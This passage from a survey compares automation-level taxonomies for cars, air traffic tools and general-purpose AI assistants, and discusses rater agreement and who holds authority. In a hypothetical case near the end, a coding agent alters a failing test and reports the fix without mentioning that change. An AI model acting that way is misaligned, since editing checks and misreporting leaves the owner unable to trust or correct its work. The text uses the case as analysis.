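The six driving levels are the most widely used of these schemes, and they have clearer rules than most. Technology and Society, an engineering magazine, credits SAE with a precise definition of the driving task, which made its levels less ambiguous than an earlier set from the American road safety regulator. In simplified form, a person can classify a feature by going through these steps:

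1. Check whether the feature steers the car or controls its speed for a sustained period. If it does neither, the driver is at level 0. If it does one of them, the feature is at level 1.
2. If it does both, find out who watches for events and responds to them, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. If the driver has to do any of this, the feature is at level 2.
3. If the feature does all of this itself, find out who provides the fallback, which means dealing with a failure or with conditions that the feature cannot handle. If a person has to be ready to take over, the feature is at level 3.
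4. If the feature provides its own fallback, check its operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers meant it to work. These might be certain roads, speeds and weather. With a limited domain the feature is at level 4, and without such limits it is at level 5.

A feature that steers and controls speed on a motorway while the driver watches the road stops at the second step, so it is at level 2. Better steering alone would not raise its level, because a higher level requires the car to watch for events and the driver to be allowed to stop watching.

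The domain affects the level only at the last step, so features at the same level can differ greatly in where they work. A shuttle that crosses one car park at walking pace and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be at level 4. Level 1 covers both steering alone and speed control alone, although these leave the driver with different work. Kaliardos (2022) counted 24 functional states across the six levels.

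Automatic emergency braking, which stops the car when a crash is imminent, falls outside the scheme. In the 2016 edition, SAE explained that such systems act only for a moment, so they neither change nor remove the driver's role in driving. In the 2021 edition, SAE also excluded warnings and noted that cars with automation at any level may have crash avoidance features. At level 3 or above, avoiding crashes is part of the driving that the automated feature does.

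The exclusion makes sense if the purpose is to say who is driving, because a driver has to drive the same way whether or not the car can brake by itself in an emergency. Compared with older schemes, though, the result is odd. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens put a combat aircraft's system at level 7 if it takes control when the pilot does not react. Emergency braking does much the same thing in a car, but it does not raise the car's level in SAE's scheme. The driving level is therefore no help to a researcher studying how drivers respond to a machine that overrides them.

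Published guides also differ on where emergency braking belongs. *Defining the 6 Levels of Self-Driving Autonomy*, González's chart for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, puts it at level 0 because it doesn't drive the vehicle. This is close to SAE's reasoning, since a driver whose only help is emergency braking still does all the driving. Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars* lists emergency braking at level 2, though the page is meant to be a text version of SAE's own chart. It also lists adaptive cruise control at level 2, whereas Kim and colleagues put it at level 1.

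Some disagreements arise because one feature name can cover different systems, so classifying a feature by its name alone sometimes gives the wrong level. Jamieson and Skraaning report that SAE's 2016 edition excluded lane-keeping assistance along with emergency braking, but Kim and colleagues place it at level 1. Both can be right, because "lane-keeping assistance" can mean a system that nudges the car back when it drifts over a line or one that steers all the time.

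### What people use the driving levels for

In the 2018 edition, SAE listed four purposes for its levels: to clarify the driver's role, help settle the scope of laws and regulations, provide a framework for technical requirements, and make communication clearer and quicker. It would be unfair to reject the levels for failing to predict how well people will drive, since that is not one of the listed purposes.

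The levels serve the first purpose fairly well. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the American road safety regulator, tells drivers that they drive and monitor at level 2, must be available to take over at level 3, and ride at levels 4 and 5. Whether a person can do what level 3 requires is a separate dispute. But the summary describes the person's role in the same words at levels 4 and 5, so a passenger who only wants to know what to do has little need for six separate levels.

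Kim and colleagues studied the other purposes of levels by holding a three-hour workshop with seven European experts from research, government and the car industry, and by looking at advertisements and owners' manuals. Carmakers used levels in publicity and to set rough goals for a new model, then switched to naming specific features during development. Policymakers used levels to explain automation to the public, then switched to features and requirements when they wrote rules. Levels seem to have been useful for starting discussions but not detailed enough for developing cars or writing rules.

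Kim and colleagues found that carmakers did not use the levels in the manuals for several level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPilot Assist. They suggested that this might be because a manual is in effect a legal document. A driver who learned about the levels from an advertisement would therefore have to work out alone which level matches the brand name in the manual.

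Some companies also use "L2+" to advertise systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. These systems are still level 2 because the driver must watch the road, but the plus sign suggests something close to level 3. Kim and colleagues cite a European survey in which 92% of consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before any car with a level 3 system had reached the European market. The survey does not show that the levels caused this mistake, since brand names and news reports could also have caused it.

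Kim and colleagues propose separating what a system can do, and where, from what the person must do. Experts would use the detailed version, and the public would see a few named modes such as assisted driving and supervised automation. A single number would no longer be treated as describing both the machine and the driver's job. However, the detailed version would have more categories on which experts could disagree.

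### A taxonomy for air traffic tools

The best case for classifying working systems comes from SESAR, the programme to modernise European air traffic management. SESAR needed to compare existing examples of automation and draw design principles from them. Its researchers developed a new taxonomy, published by Luca Save and Beatrice Feuerberg in 2012, because different mental functions can be automated to different extents.

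The taxonomy keeps the four stages of the 2000 model but has a separate set of levels for each one. Apart from manual work, there are five levels for information acquisition, five for information analysis, six for decision and action selection, and eight for action implementation. Designers no longer have to classify a radar using levels written for suggestions and vetoes. Including manual work at each stage, there are 6 × 6 × 7 × 9 = 2,268 possible profiles, although many would make no sense as real tools.

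Save and Feuerberg developed the levels by going back and forth between theory and 26 examples of automation from aircraft and control centres. *Guidance Material for HP Automation Support* (Save, Tomasello and colleagues, 2012) collected such examples in a 218-page annex as evidence for design guidelines. The contributors included people working on behalf of Airbus and the Italian and German air traffic services, so the industry that was supposed to use the scheme helped make it.

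The collision avoidance system on airliners, TCAS, shows how the taxonomy works. It detects nearby aircraft, warns the pilots about them, and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The classification below is original, and assumes that the pilots fly the manoeuvre by hand:

| Stage | What the system does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | It collects signals from other aircraft and highlights those that its designers' criteria pick out | 5 of 5, if the pilots cannot see the criteria |
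| Information analysis | It works out which aircraft are a threat, using limits set by its designers, and raises an alert | 5 of 5 |
| Decision and action selection | It proposes a manoeuvre, and the pilots can choose a different one | 2 of 6 |
| Action implementation | It shows how fast to climb or descend, and the pilots move the controls | 2 of 8 |

The profile is therefore (5, 5, 2, 2). On some aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself while the pilots watch, and they can disconnect it. That version would be at level 4 for decisions, where the system decides and informs the person, and level 6 for action, where it starts and carries out a sequence that the person can monitor and interrupt. The profile becomes (5, 5, 4, 6). A designer can see that the change affects the last two stages, and that pilots may get less practice at the manoeuvre but receive the same information.

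But two of the four ratings are open to argument. For acquisition, level 4 differs from level 5 only in that the criteria for highlighting are visible to the user. Pilots learn roughly how the system picks out a threat, but the display does not show this. Raters might therefore disagree about whether the criteria count as visible.

The decision rating is more important. Pilots can physically ignore an instruction to climb, but their rules normally require them to follow it unless that would be dangerous. A rater who goes by the equipment will choose level 2, where people are free to come up with their own option. A rater who goes by the rules might choose level 3, where people can only accept what the system offers or ask for something else. The two raters agree on every fact about the system but disagree about whether a level describes what pilots are physically able to do or what the rules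 allow.

This taxonomy is much better than a single number for comparing tools. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, for example, expects air traffic management in Europe to operate at "automation level 0" by 2030 and at level 2 by 2035. Those numbers belong to a different scale and may be useful as targets, but readers couldn't tell from the zero that controllers will still have highly automated alerts in 2030.

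Save and Feuerberg adjusted the taxonomy's levels to fit its 26 examples, so its success with those examples is weaker evidence than it seems. A harder test would use tools they had not seen and raters who had not helped write the definitions.

### Agreement between raters

No published study seems to have had people independently classify a good sample of working systems by any of these schemes and measured how often they agreed. In the 2014 meta-analysis, two researchers checked a ranking that a third had made, which catches mistakes but does not show how they would have ranked the same items on their own. The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* describes a project, coordinated with the American regulator, that aimed to produce a method for classifying new driving features. A written method helps, but people can still apply it differently.

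There are signs that agreement might be poor. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Parker and others, which found that inconsistent descriptions of automation may prevent even researchers from recognising the actual level in an experiment. This makes the results harder to interpret and repeat. *Inter-rater reliability of query/probe-based techniques for measuring situation awareness*, a study from a neighbouring subject, had experts supply the correct answers to questions about the state of a simulated nuclear plant. Their agreement was only moderate, although the questions seemed direct. Experts may well also disagree about whether a criterion is "visible".

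The percentage of matching answers is a misleading measure of agreement, because raters match some of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two people each classify 100 driving features, calling 70 of them level 2 and 30 of them level 1, and agree on 80. By chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. That is usually considered moderate, although 80% sounds high.

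If trained raters who had no part in designing the scheme reached a kappa of at least 0.8 at every stage, that would be good reason to accept that people can classify working systems reliably. If kappa stayed below about 0.6, researchers could not safely compare "level 4" systems from different studies, and a regulator could not base a legal duty on a system's level. These thresholds are a judgement, and a team using levels to start a discussion could accept much less agreement than a court could.

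The sample would have to be larger than Save and Feuerberg's. If raters used four levels about equally often and kappa were 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.62 to 0.98 with 26 tools and 0.71 to 0.89 with 100. Raters should also work from the same technical descriptions, or the results will partly reflect differences in the information they had.

Two raters can agree well at each stage and still disagree often about whole profiles. If they match on 85% of tools at each of four stages, and their disagreements at different stages are unrelated, they will give the same profile to only 0.85⁴, or 52%, of the tools. Merging levels would raise that figure, but designers would lose some of the detail that made the taxonomy better than a single number.

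The study should therefore report which levels raters confuse, as well as how often. Confusing levels 4 and 5 for acquisition on TCAS would probably do little harm. Confusing levels 2 and 3 for a driving feature would be much worse, because a driver who believed the higher rating might stop watching the road. A scheme could have a respectable overall kappa and still be unsafe to use if most of its errors were between those two driving levels.

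## Level of automation, authority, autonomy and responsibility

Raters can disagree about the level of automation of TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, because some go by what the pilots are physically able to do and others by what the rules allow. A single level tends to combine these two questions with how far the system can operate without help and who is responsible if two aircraft collide.

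### Four questions about one machine

Strictly speaking, a level of automation describes who does the work. Authority is the right to make or override a decision, whoever carries it out. Autonomy has several meanings, but the useful one here is how far a machine can operate without help, which depends on which conditions it can handle and for how long it can run. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the result, whether to a court, an employer or an injured passenger.

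The answers differ even in quite ordinary machines:

| System | Who does the work | Who may decide or override | How far it can operate unaided | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance that advises pilots | The machine picks the manoeuvre, and the pilots fly it | The pilots | It finds threats by itself but cannot move the aircraft | The pilots and the airline |
| Car at driving level 2 | The car steers and controls its speed | The driver | Only while the driver watches the road | The driver, according to the manufacturer |
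| Automatic emergency braking | The car brakes | The car, if the driver is late | For a few seconds, in one kind of emergency | The driver |
| Lift | The machine does nearly everything | The passenger picks the floor, and firefighters can override | All day, but only in its own shaft | The owner and the maintenance company |

The last column simplifies responsibility, which depends on each country's law. The entry for emergency braking follows Inagaki (2008), *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*. Japan's national programme for safer vehicles holds the driver responsible for safe driving, even though some emergency braking systems brake without the driver deciding to.

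The level 2 car does far more of the driving than emergency braking, which does very little, but it has less authority because the driver can overrule it at any moment. The lift is more autonomous than either because it runs all day without a supervisor, although passengers still decide where it goes. The ranking of these three machines therefore depends on which column is used.

The 2014 meta-analysis of the lumberjack effect also fails to separate these questions. It describes the continuum of levels partly by how much the person does and partly by "the amount of automation autonomy and responsibility". Responsibility here may only mean having a task, as when someone is responsible for the steering, in which case it adds nothing to the question of who does the work. If it means being accountable for the result, the description is wrong about emergency braking.

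This loose wording does not affect the ranking of the experiments, because the three postulates behind it concern only stages and levels. But it does limit what the results can show. In the life-support experiment, for example, the action aid did more work than the advice aid, but it waited for the student to confirm, so the students had the final say with both. A loss of authority therefore cannot explain why the action group was worse at manual control. Such experiments also cannot show that a manufacturer should be answerable for more as the level rises, because none of the aids changed who was answerable.

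### Collision avoidance in the air

TCAS locates other aircraft by sending radio signals that their equipment answers. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. According to Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, the aircraft are 15 to 35 seconds from their closest approach when these instructions are given, and the pilots should respond within five seconds.

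The machine does everything except fly the manoeuvre. The pilots keep authority and may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong.

On 1 July 2002, two airliners equipped with the collision avoidance system TCAS collided over southern Germany. One crew descended as TCAS instructed. The other crew also descended, although their TCAS told them to climb, because an air traffic controller had told them to descend. They had the authority to ignore TCAS but were in a poor position to use that authority. TCAS coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft, so a pilot who does the opposite of one instruction will probably move the same way as the other aircraft.

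One remedy is a stricter rule that pilots must obey TCAS even when a controller disagrees. This rule reduces the pilots' authority without changing the equipment or the division of work. The system is still at level 4 on the short list of ten levels, because the computer suggests one action and the person carries it out.

Another remedy is to let the aircraft fly the manoeuvre. Inagaki's (2018) lecture *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* ("Automated driving for what, and for whom?") describes a version in which the pilot presses a button to approve the manoeuvre and the aircraft then flies it. This system is at level 5. The pilot does less work but keeps the same authority, since nothing happens without the pilot's approval. So the level can rise without changing authority, which can itself fall at a constant level.

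In the version that flies the manoeuvre automatically, the pilots lose the right to decide whether it starts but keep the right to stop it. A designer has to specify both rights, because the right to stop the manoeuvre is of little use if it is over before the pilots understand it.

None of these changes settles who is responsible for a collision. A crew that obeys a faulty instruction might reasonably blame the manufacturer, especially if the rules required them to obey. That argument is weaker if they pressed a button to approve the instruction, even if they had only five seconds to judge it.

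### When the machine should have the last word

Many designers follow the principle of human-centred automation, under which the person must always have final authority over the machine. Levels 1 to 5 are compatible with this principle, but from level 6 the machine can act without the person's consent. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, has argued since the 1990s that safety sometimes requires these higher levels.

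His best example is an engine failure during take-off, when the pilot has to decide whether to stop or continue. The standard rule is to stop below V1, the take-off decision speed, and to take off once the aircraft has reached it. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers 72 metres of runway every second, so a pilot who hesitates for three seconds uses up more than 200 metres.

Inagaki analysed this case mathematically and concluded that the pilot should have authority over the decision far below V1, but that the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed. Between these speeds, who should have authority depends on the situation. The best choice can therefore change within a few seconds, so no single level of automation describes the whole take-off.

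A person can also grant authority in advance. In 1995 a Boeing 757 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia. When the ground warning sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied full thrust but left the speed brakes extended, which slowed the climb. Inagaki thought that retracting them automatically could have prevented the accident. Hardly anyone would want full thrust and speed brakes together, so automatic retraction would have served the pilot's latest intention. He would let a machine take such life-saving actions if the operator had approved them beforehand. The pilot could then decide on the ground, with time to think, rather than seconds before a crash.

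Some emergencies leave no time for a veto. For these, Inagaki and two colleagues added level 6.5 in 1997. The lecture of 2018 gives a working example of this level and of the levels on either side:

| Level | When the person hears about the action | Say beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Before it, with a countdown | A veto | An aircraft descends after its cabin loses pressure |
| 6.5 | As it begins | None | A train brakes because it is approaching a stop signal too fast |
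| 7 | Afterwards | None | An aircraft moves its rudder to correct for a weak engine |

The extra level is meant to prevent surprises. In 1994 an Airbus A330 crashed on a test flight at Toulouse after its autopilot changed mode and kept raising the nose, although one engine was idling. The pilots had not noticed the change and could not understand what the autopilot was doing. An announcement might have helped them. At Nagoya the same year, the pilot of an Airbus A300 kept pushing the nose down until the aircraft stalled, even though he knew that the autopilot was commanding a climb away from the runway, so an announcement would not have been enough.

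Level 6.5 gives the person earlier information than level 7 but no more authority. This is useful to a designer, but it means the number combines authority with the timing of information, which the designer could state separately.

### Warning the driver or braking

Machines make mistakes too, so a designer has to compare the harm from a person who acts too late with the harm from a machine that acts when it shouldn't. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, did this for a car whose driver has not braked although the vehicle ahead is slowing sharply. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes. Let *s* be the probability that it recognises the danger, *d* the probability that it correctly detects that the driver is not braking, and *r* the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning. The chance of preventing an accident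 is then

*s* × *d* × *r* with a warning, and *s* × *d* with automatic braking.

In a real emergency, braking is at least as good as a warning, because *r* cannot be more than 1. But if the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, needless braking is worse than a needless warning, because the car behind may hit the braking car.

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 0.95, *d* is 0.98 and *r* is 0.7. In 100 emergencies, automatic braking prevents about 93 accidents and a warning prevents about 65, a difference of 28. Suppose the computer also checks ten million safe situations in which the driver is not braking, and mistakes one in 10,000 of them for an emergency. It will brake needlessly about 980 times, or 35 times for each extra accident it prevents. If all accidents are equally serious, automatic braking is worthwhile only when fewer than one in 35 needless stops causes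 an accident.

The case for giving the machine authority therefore depends on how accurate it is, how common real emergencies are, and how slow people are. If the machine made one false detection in a million instead of one in 10,000, it would cause about ten needless stops while preventing 28 extra accidents, and the case for braking would be very strong.

Inagaki and Sheridan also thought it might be unwise to hold people responsible just because they had all the authority, if they had almost no time to use it. Automatic emergency braking solves the problem of time, but the driver may then be held responsible for a stop the car initiated. A fair rule might hold the manufacturer responsible for needless braking and the driver for following too closely, although the two causes could be hard to separate after a crash.

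### The driver who does not answer

Under the 2016 edition of SAE's standard, a level 3 car disengages some time after asking the driver to take over, even if nobody responds. At 120 km/h, a car covers 333 metres in ten seconds, and a driver who has been reading may need longer than that to understand the situation.

In their 2018 critique of level 3, Inagaki and Sheridan used the ten levels, with the added 6.5, to generate different requests:

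| Design | What the car asks | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request | Take over within a set time | The car disengages, and nobody is driving |
| Level 5 | Take over, and the car will disengage once it detects that the driver has done so | The car keeps control and tries to reach a safe state, such as stopping on the shoulder |
| Level 6 | Take over within a set time, or refuse | The car disengages, though it would have kept control after a refusal |
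| Level 6.5 | Take over immediately | The car disengages almost at once, and nobody is driving |

They ranked the designs by expected utility, which weighs each outcome by its probability. The level 5 request came first, followed by level 6, the basic request and level 6.5. The comparison between the first and third is simple. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over, *a* the benefit if the driver does, *b* the benefit if the car brings itself to a safe state, and *c* the cost of having nobody in control. Then

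basic request: *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*

level 5 request: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The level 5 request is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive whenever some drivers fail to respond and the car's own attempt is better than having nobody in control.

This result assumes that drivers are equally likely to respond to both requests. They might not be, because a driver who knows the car will stop safely has less reason to hurry. Suppose 90% respond to the basic request but only 80% to the level 5 request. The level 5 request is still better unless *a* is greater than 2*b* + *c*, which would mean that a takeover by the driver is worth much more than a safe stop. Inagaki and Sheridan's conclusion therefore holds even if drivers become moderately complacent.

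A more serious difficulty is that the car may request help because something has broken. If its forward camera has failed, it may only be able to brake in its lane, and *b* could be small or even negative. It is still better for the car to keep control if stopping blind does less harm than continuing to move with no driver.

The level 5 design does not fit the 2016 standard, because at level 3 the person has to provide the fallback and at level 4 the car does not need to rely on any help. The 2014 edition had a category for it, "high automation", in which the car alerts the driver but can reach a safe state if nobody responds. Inagaki and Sheridan proposed either restoring this category between levels 3 and 4 or changing level 3 to include it.

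Their criticism concerns the car's behaviour, but the levels leave a similar gap in responsibility. A person at level 3 is allowed to stop watching the road. Inagaki asked whether that person is also free of the legal duty to foresee and avoid an accident, or could still be negligent. The level doesn't determine which. If the law lets people look away but then blames them for missing what they would have seen, they can't safely look away.

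### Blame at level 2

This conflict is worse at level 2, where the driver must watch the road all the time. Walter Huang died in California in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier. Tesla denied responsibility, saying that he knew its Autopilot system was imperfect and that the crash could have happened only if he was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga discuss this case in arguing that the driving levels shift blame to drivers. They write that a level 2 driver may feel like a passenger at times but remains "the fully liable driver" in the manufacturer's view.

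Canellas and Haga rely on a legal test of foreseeability. A designer can be liable for an accident if scientists already knew of a systematic connection between that kind of accident and the failure to take a precaution that the designer omitted. They think the evidence on monitoring meets this test, because researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot watch a machine reliably for long. A manufacturer that gives drivers this job should therefore expect some of them to fail at it.

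This is a strong argument against relying on drivers' attention, but a weaker one against levels. In the statement as they quote it, Tesla cites what the driver knew and the warnings the car gave, and does not mention level 2. A manufacturer could say the same if the levels did not exist. SAE also states that its scheme "is not a specification and imposes no requirements", so a court could accept that a car was at level 2 and still find its design negligent.

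Canellas and Haga's best evidence against the SAE scheme, given in a footnote, is that its levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect what the manufacturer intended the feature to do. A manufacturer that calls a feature level 2 therefore decides that the driver is supposed to supervise it, without having to show that drivers can. If lawmakers then base liability on the level, the manufacturer has helped to decide who is liable for its own mistakes.

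### Control and automation as two dimensions

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to the single scale because it implies that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, proposes two independent dimensions instead, and for complex and poorly understood tasks recommends designs that are high on both. Pain relief after an operation illustrates all four combinations:

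| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High patient control | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents an overdose | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine uses sensors and medical data to choose a safe dose |
| Low patient control | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The machine chooses every dose without asking the patient |

A measure of the machine's work alone would miss much of the difference between the design at the top right and the one below it. But the patient and the machine control different decisions, because the patient decides when to ask for the drug and the machine decides how much to give. If the patient wants a larger dose than the machine allows, either the request or the limit must be overridden. Control and automation can both be high for the pump as a whole, but someone must still have authority over each dose.

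Sheridan and Verplank's scale was meant for a single decision, so Shneiderman's objection applies mainly to people who use it for whole systems. Even for one decision, a higher level of automation does not always mean less human control, since the person still decides what to do at levels 2 to 4. The trade-off that worries Shneiderman becomes substantial at level 6.

Control is harder to keep when a machine acts too fast for a person to approve each action. A phone camera adjusts focus and exposure this quickly, but the user still has a good deal of control, because the screen previews the picture, a touch moves the focus, and a bad photograph can be retaken. The user doesn't need to review each of the machine's actions if the result can wait for review and mistakes are easy to reverse.

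Neither condition holds in a car that is about to crash. Shneiderman accepts this and lists airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers among the devices that leave no time for human control. Trading algorithms fall somewhere between the camera and the airbag. They have caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes, but market managers with adequate records can often repair the damage afterwards. Such repair is a kind of control, but it does little for a trader who has already gone bankrupt.

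People therefore cannot keep high control over each action when the machine acts faster than they can review it and the harm is permanent. They can still set limits in advance, decide where the machine may operate, and withdraw it if its record is poor. Whether that counts as high control depends on the definition. Shneiderman offers no measure of control, though he calls for research to develop one. Without one, two designers could place the same airbag at different heights on his chart.

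### Specifying authority separately

Defenders of levels can accept most of this and reply that a level describes only how the work is divided. On this view, a designer who also needs to specify authority should do so separately, and lawmakers should settle responsibility. The National Academies report on human-AI teams, which lists the two separately, takes much the same approach.

The defenders' reply works well for the first two stages of the 2000 model, because highlighting an aircraft or predicting its path involves no right to act. It does not work for the ten-level list as it stands, because levels 5 and 6 differ only in how the computer treats the person's silence. SAE's levels 2 and 3 differ partly in whether the person has a duty to watch the road. In both schemes, the definitions of the levels already include some of what the defenders want to specify separately.

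With a small repair, the list could become a scale of work alone, running from no help, through listing options and choosing one, to carrying it out. Approval, veto and notice would move to a separate statement of authority. For emergency braking, that statement might let the car start braking when a collision is less than a second away, let the driver cancel by pressing hard on the accelerator, and forbid the car to steer. A regulator could then shorten the one-second limit to half a second, or remove the driver's right to cancel, without changing the car's level on the work scale.

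## Can the taxonomies describe general-purpose AI assistants?

A regulator can specify who may start or cancel emergency braking because the system's function is known in advance. General-purpose AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT have no fixed list of functions. They run on language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can respond to written requests on almost any subject. The same person might ask an assistant to explain a blood test, draft a letter to a landlord and correct a spreadsheet.

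The older schemes assume that a machine has a fixed function, such as keeping aircraft apart, and that a designer sets the level before anyone uses it. The four-stage model also works only if an observer can tell where the machine stops analysing and starts choosing. With an assistant, the user can add a new function by asking for it, and can change the division of work with the next message. For example, a user who asks "What are my options?" keeps the choice, but can then hand it over by writing "pick the best one and send it".

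Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of automation in which the division of work between person and machine changes during use. An assistant is adaptable when the user changes that division by writing "ask me first", and adaptive when it stops to ask without being told. But an autopilot has a limited set of modes that engineers built and named, while an assistant's user can invent an arrangement in one sentence, even one as vague as "use your judgement".

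### A coding agent repairs a fault

A coding agent is an assistant that can open and change files and run programs. Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders over £100 but has charged some customers for delivery on such orders. The owner asks an agent to fix the fault. The agent finds that the shop's software subtracts discounts before it checks whether the order is over £100, so a customer with £110 of goods and a £15 discount code pays for delivery.

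There are two reasonable fixes. The software could compare the price before the discount, which would cost the shop money, or the shop could reword its promise, which might annoy customers. The agent changes the software, runs the shop's automated tests, finds one that expects the old rule, edits that test, and reports that it has fixed the delivery charge.

The table classifies each step by stage and level. The numbers refer to the short list of ten levels published in 2000, and the ratings are illustrative.

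| Step | Stage | Level | How clear is the coding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the files | Information acquisition | High: the owner sees only what the agent picks out | Clear |
| Diagnose the fault | Information analysis | High: the agent names one cause | Clear |
| Choose the fix | Decision and action selection | 7: the agent goes ahead and then informs the owner | The stage is clear, but the level depends on the owner's request |
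| Edit the software | Action implementation | High: the agent writes the new lines | Fairly clear, but writing them involves further choices |
| Run the tests and alter one | All four | High at each | Ambiguous |
| Report to the owner | None | 7 for the new rule, 8 for the altered test | Ambiguous |

The choice of fix is a decision because the owner could accept the diagnosis and still prefer to reword the promise. The edit is harder to classify because the agent has to settle whether an order of exactly £100 qualifies for free delivery when it writes the new comparison. A programmer might consider this part of writing the line, but it determines what some customers pay.

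Testing involves every stage. The agent runs the tests, reads the results, works out why one failed, decides that the test is out of date, and changes it. Classifying all of this as "action implementation" would hide the choice to alter the test, which is probably the decision an experienced programmer would most want to check.

The four-stage model has no stage for the agent's report to the owner, although the ten-level list uses reporting to separate its upper levels. The agent told the owner about the new rule but not about the altered test, so two edits made a few seconds apart can be at different levels. If the owner can find the change to the test by asking or by looking at the record of edits, that edit is at level 8. If there were no record and the agent alone decided whether to mention the change, it would be at level 9.

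The level of a single decision can also change during a conversation. Here is another way the owner might have approached the choice of fix:

| The owner's message | What the agent does about the choice | Level |
|---|---|---|
| "Why are some customers paying for delivery?" | Nothing: it only explains the cause | 1 |
| "How could I fix that?" | It lists possible fixes | 2 if it lists them all, 3 if it lists a few |
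| "Which would you choose?" | It recommends one | 4 |
| "Do that, but show me the change first." | It prepares the edit and waits for approval | 5 |
| "Good. Fix anything similar that you find." | It repairs other faults and reports them afterwards | 7 |

In the last message, the owner sets a level for decisions that nobody has identified yet. A single level or an average would be of little use for this session. A count of the decisions at each level would make more sense, for example one at level 5 and three at level 7.

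### What the older schemes still describe

The distinction between informing people and choosing for them also applies to ordinary conversation. If a tenant asks an assistant about a letter announcing a rent increase, "Your lease allows one increase a year" is analysis, and "You should refuse to pay" is a recommendation. If the assistant writes to the landlord without asking the tenant first, it has made the decision and carried it out. A company could use this distinction to build an assistant that explains leases but never recommends a response.

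Permission settings also resemble the middle of the ten-level list. Many coding agents let the user choose which actions need approval, and an action that waits for approval is at level 5. However, a user can't realistically veto an edit that takes half a second by pressing a stop button.

The four stages can also reveal a weakness in these settings. The agent may ask "May I edit the delivery file?" without mentioning that the edit will apply the £100 limit before discounts. An owner who cannot read the code would then approve the action without making the decision about discounts. A designer who treats decision and action as separate stages can see this problem, and could have the agent ask about the delivery policy instead.

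### Where the coding breaks down

Many answers mix analysis with recommendation. An assistant might tell a tenant, "This clause is probably unenforceable, so you can safely ignore the letter." A rater can split the sentence by asking whether the tenant could accept one half and reject the other. The tenant might agree about the clause but be unwilling to risk a dispute, so the advice to ignore the letter belongs to the decision stage.

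This test fails when the assistant steers the choice by omission, for example by not listing moving out among the tenant's options. A rater would have to know all the reasonable options to notice. Engineers can often list them in advance for an aircraft or a power plant, but nobody could do that for every question people ask an assistant.

The rater must also decide how large a step to classify. A coding agent may run forty commands to repair one fault, and for each one it reads something, interprets it, chooses what to do next and does it. If the rater classifies each command separately, the agent has a high level at all four stages and the owner does almost nothing. If the rater classifies the whole repair as one step, the level at the decision stage may be lower, because the owner may have chosen the fix. Sheridan and Verplank limited their scale to a single decisive step, but that doesn't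 settle whether the step is the command or the repair.

An autopilot also makes thousands of small corrections, but engineers don't classify each one because the function is to hold a heading. A similar rule for assistants would be to classify only the choices that the user might reasonably want to make. However, a shop owner and a professional programmer would want to make different choices in the same repair, so a rater would need to know who the user was.

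These problems are a good reason not to give a whole assistant one level or one automation profile. They matter less when a rater codes a particular decision, as long as they know what the user asked for and what the assistant showed.

### Recent uses of the older scales

Few publications seem to apply the four stages to language models. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) applies them to office software. It puts dashboards under information presentation, natural language processing under analysis, and tools that give recommendations under decisions. But language processing is a technique that an assistant can use at all four stages, to read a letter, assess it, recommend a reply and write one.

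Vu and colleagues also called the last stage "physical automation" and illustrated it with factory robots and delivery vehicles. That leaves no obvious place for an agent that edits a file or makes a payment. These actions do fit the original model, since Parasuraman and colleagues counted an air traffic controller's key press as action implementation.

*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels, AL0 to AL4, from four dimensions of authority. It matches each level to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and notes that AI-SEAL, an earlier framework for software engineering, also used that scale. Reducing four dimensions to one level raises the ordering problem again. Even if each dimension had only two settings, there would be 16 combinations. A sequence of levels that adds one kind of authority at a time can include only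 five of them, so the other 11 would have to be described separately.

### Levels defined by the user's role

Feng and colleagues avoided the four stages and defined five levels of autonomy by what the user does:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over from the agent |
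| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, but may be unable to take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, removes obstacles and approves important actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only shut the agent down |

To show that an agent's level is separate from its ability, they imagined one agent handling the same request at all five levels. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 3, the agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, the same model with the same tools chooses a bullet-pointed format and asks the user to confirm.

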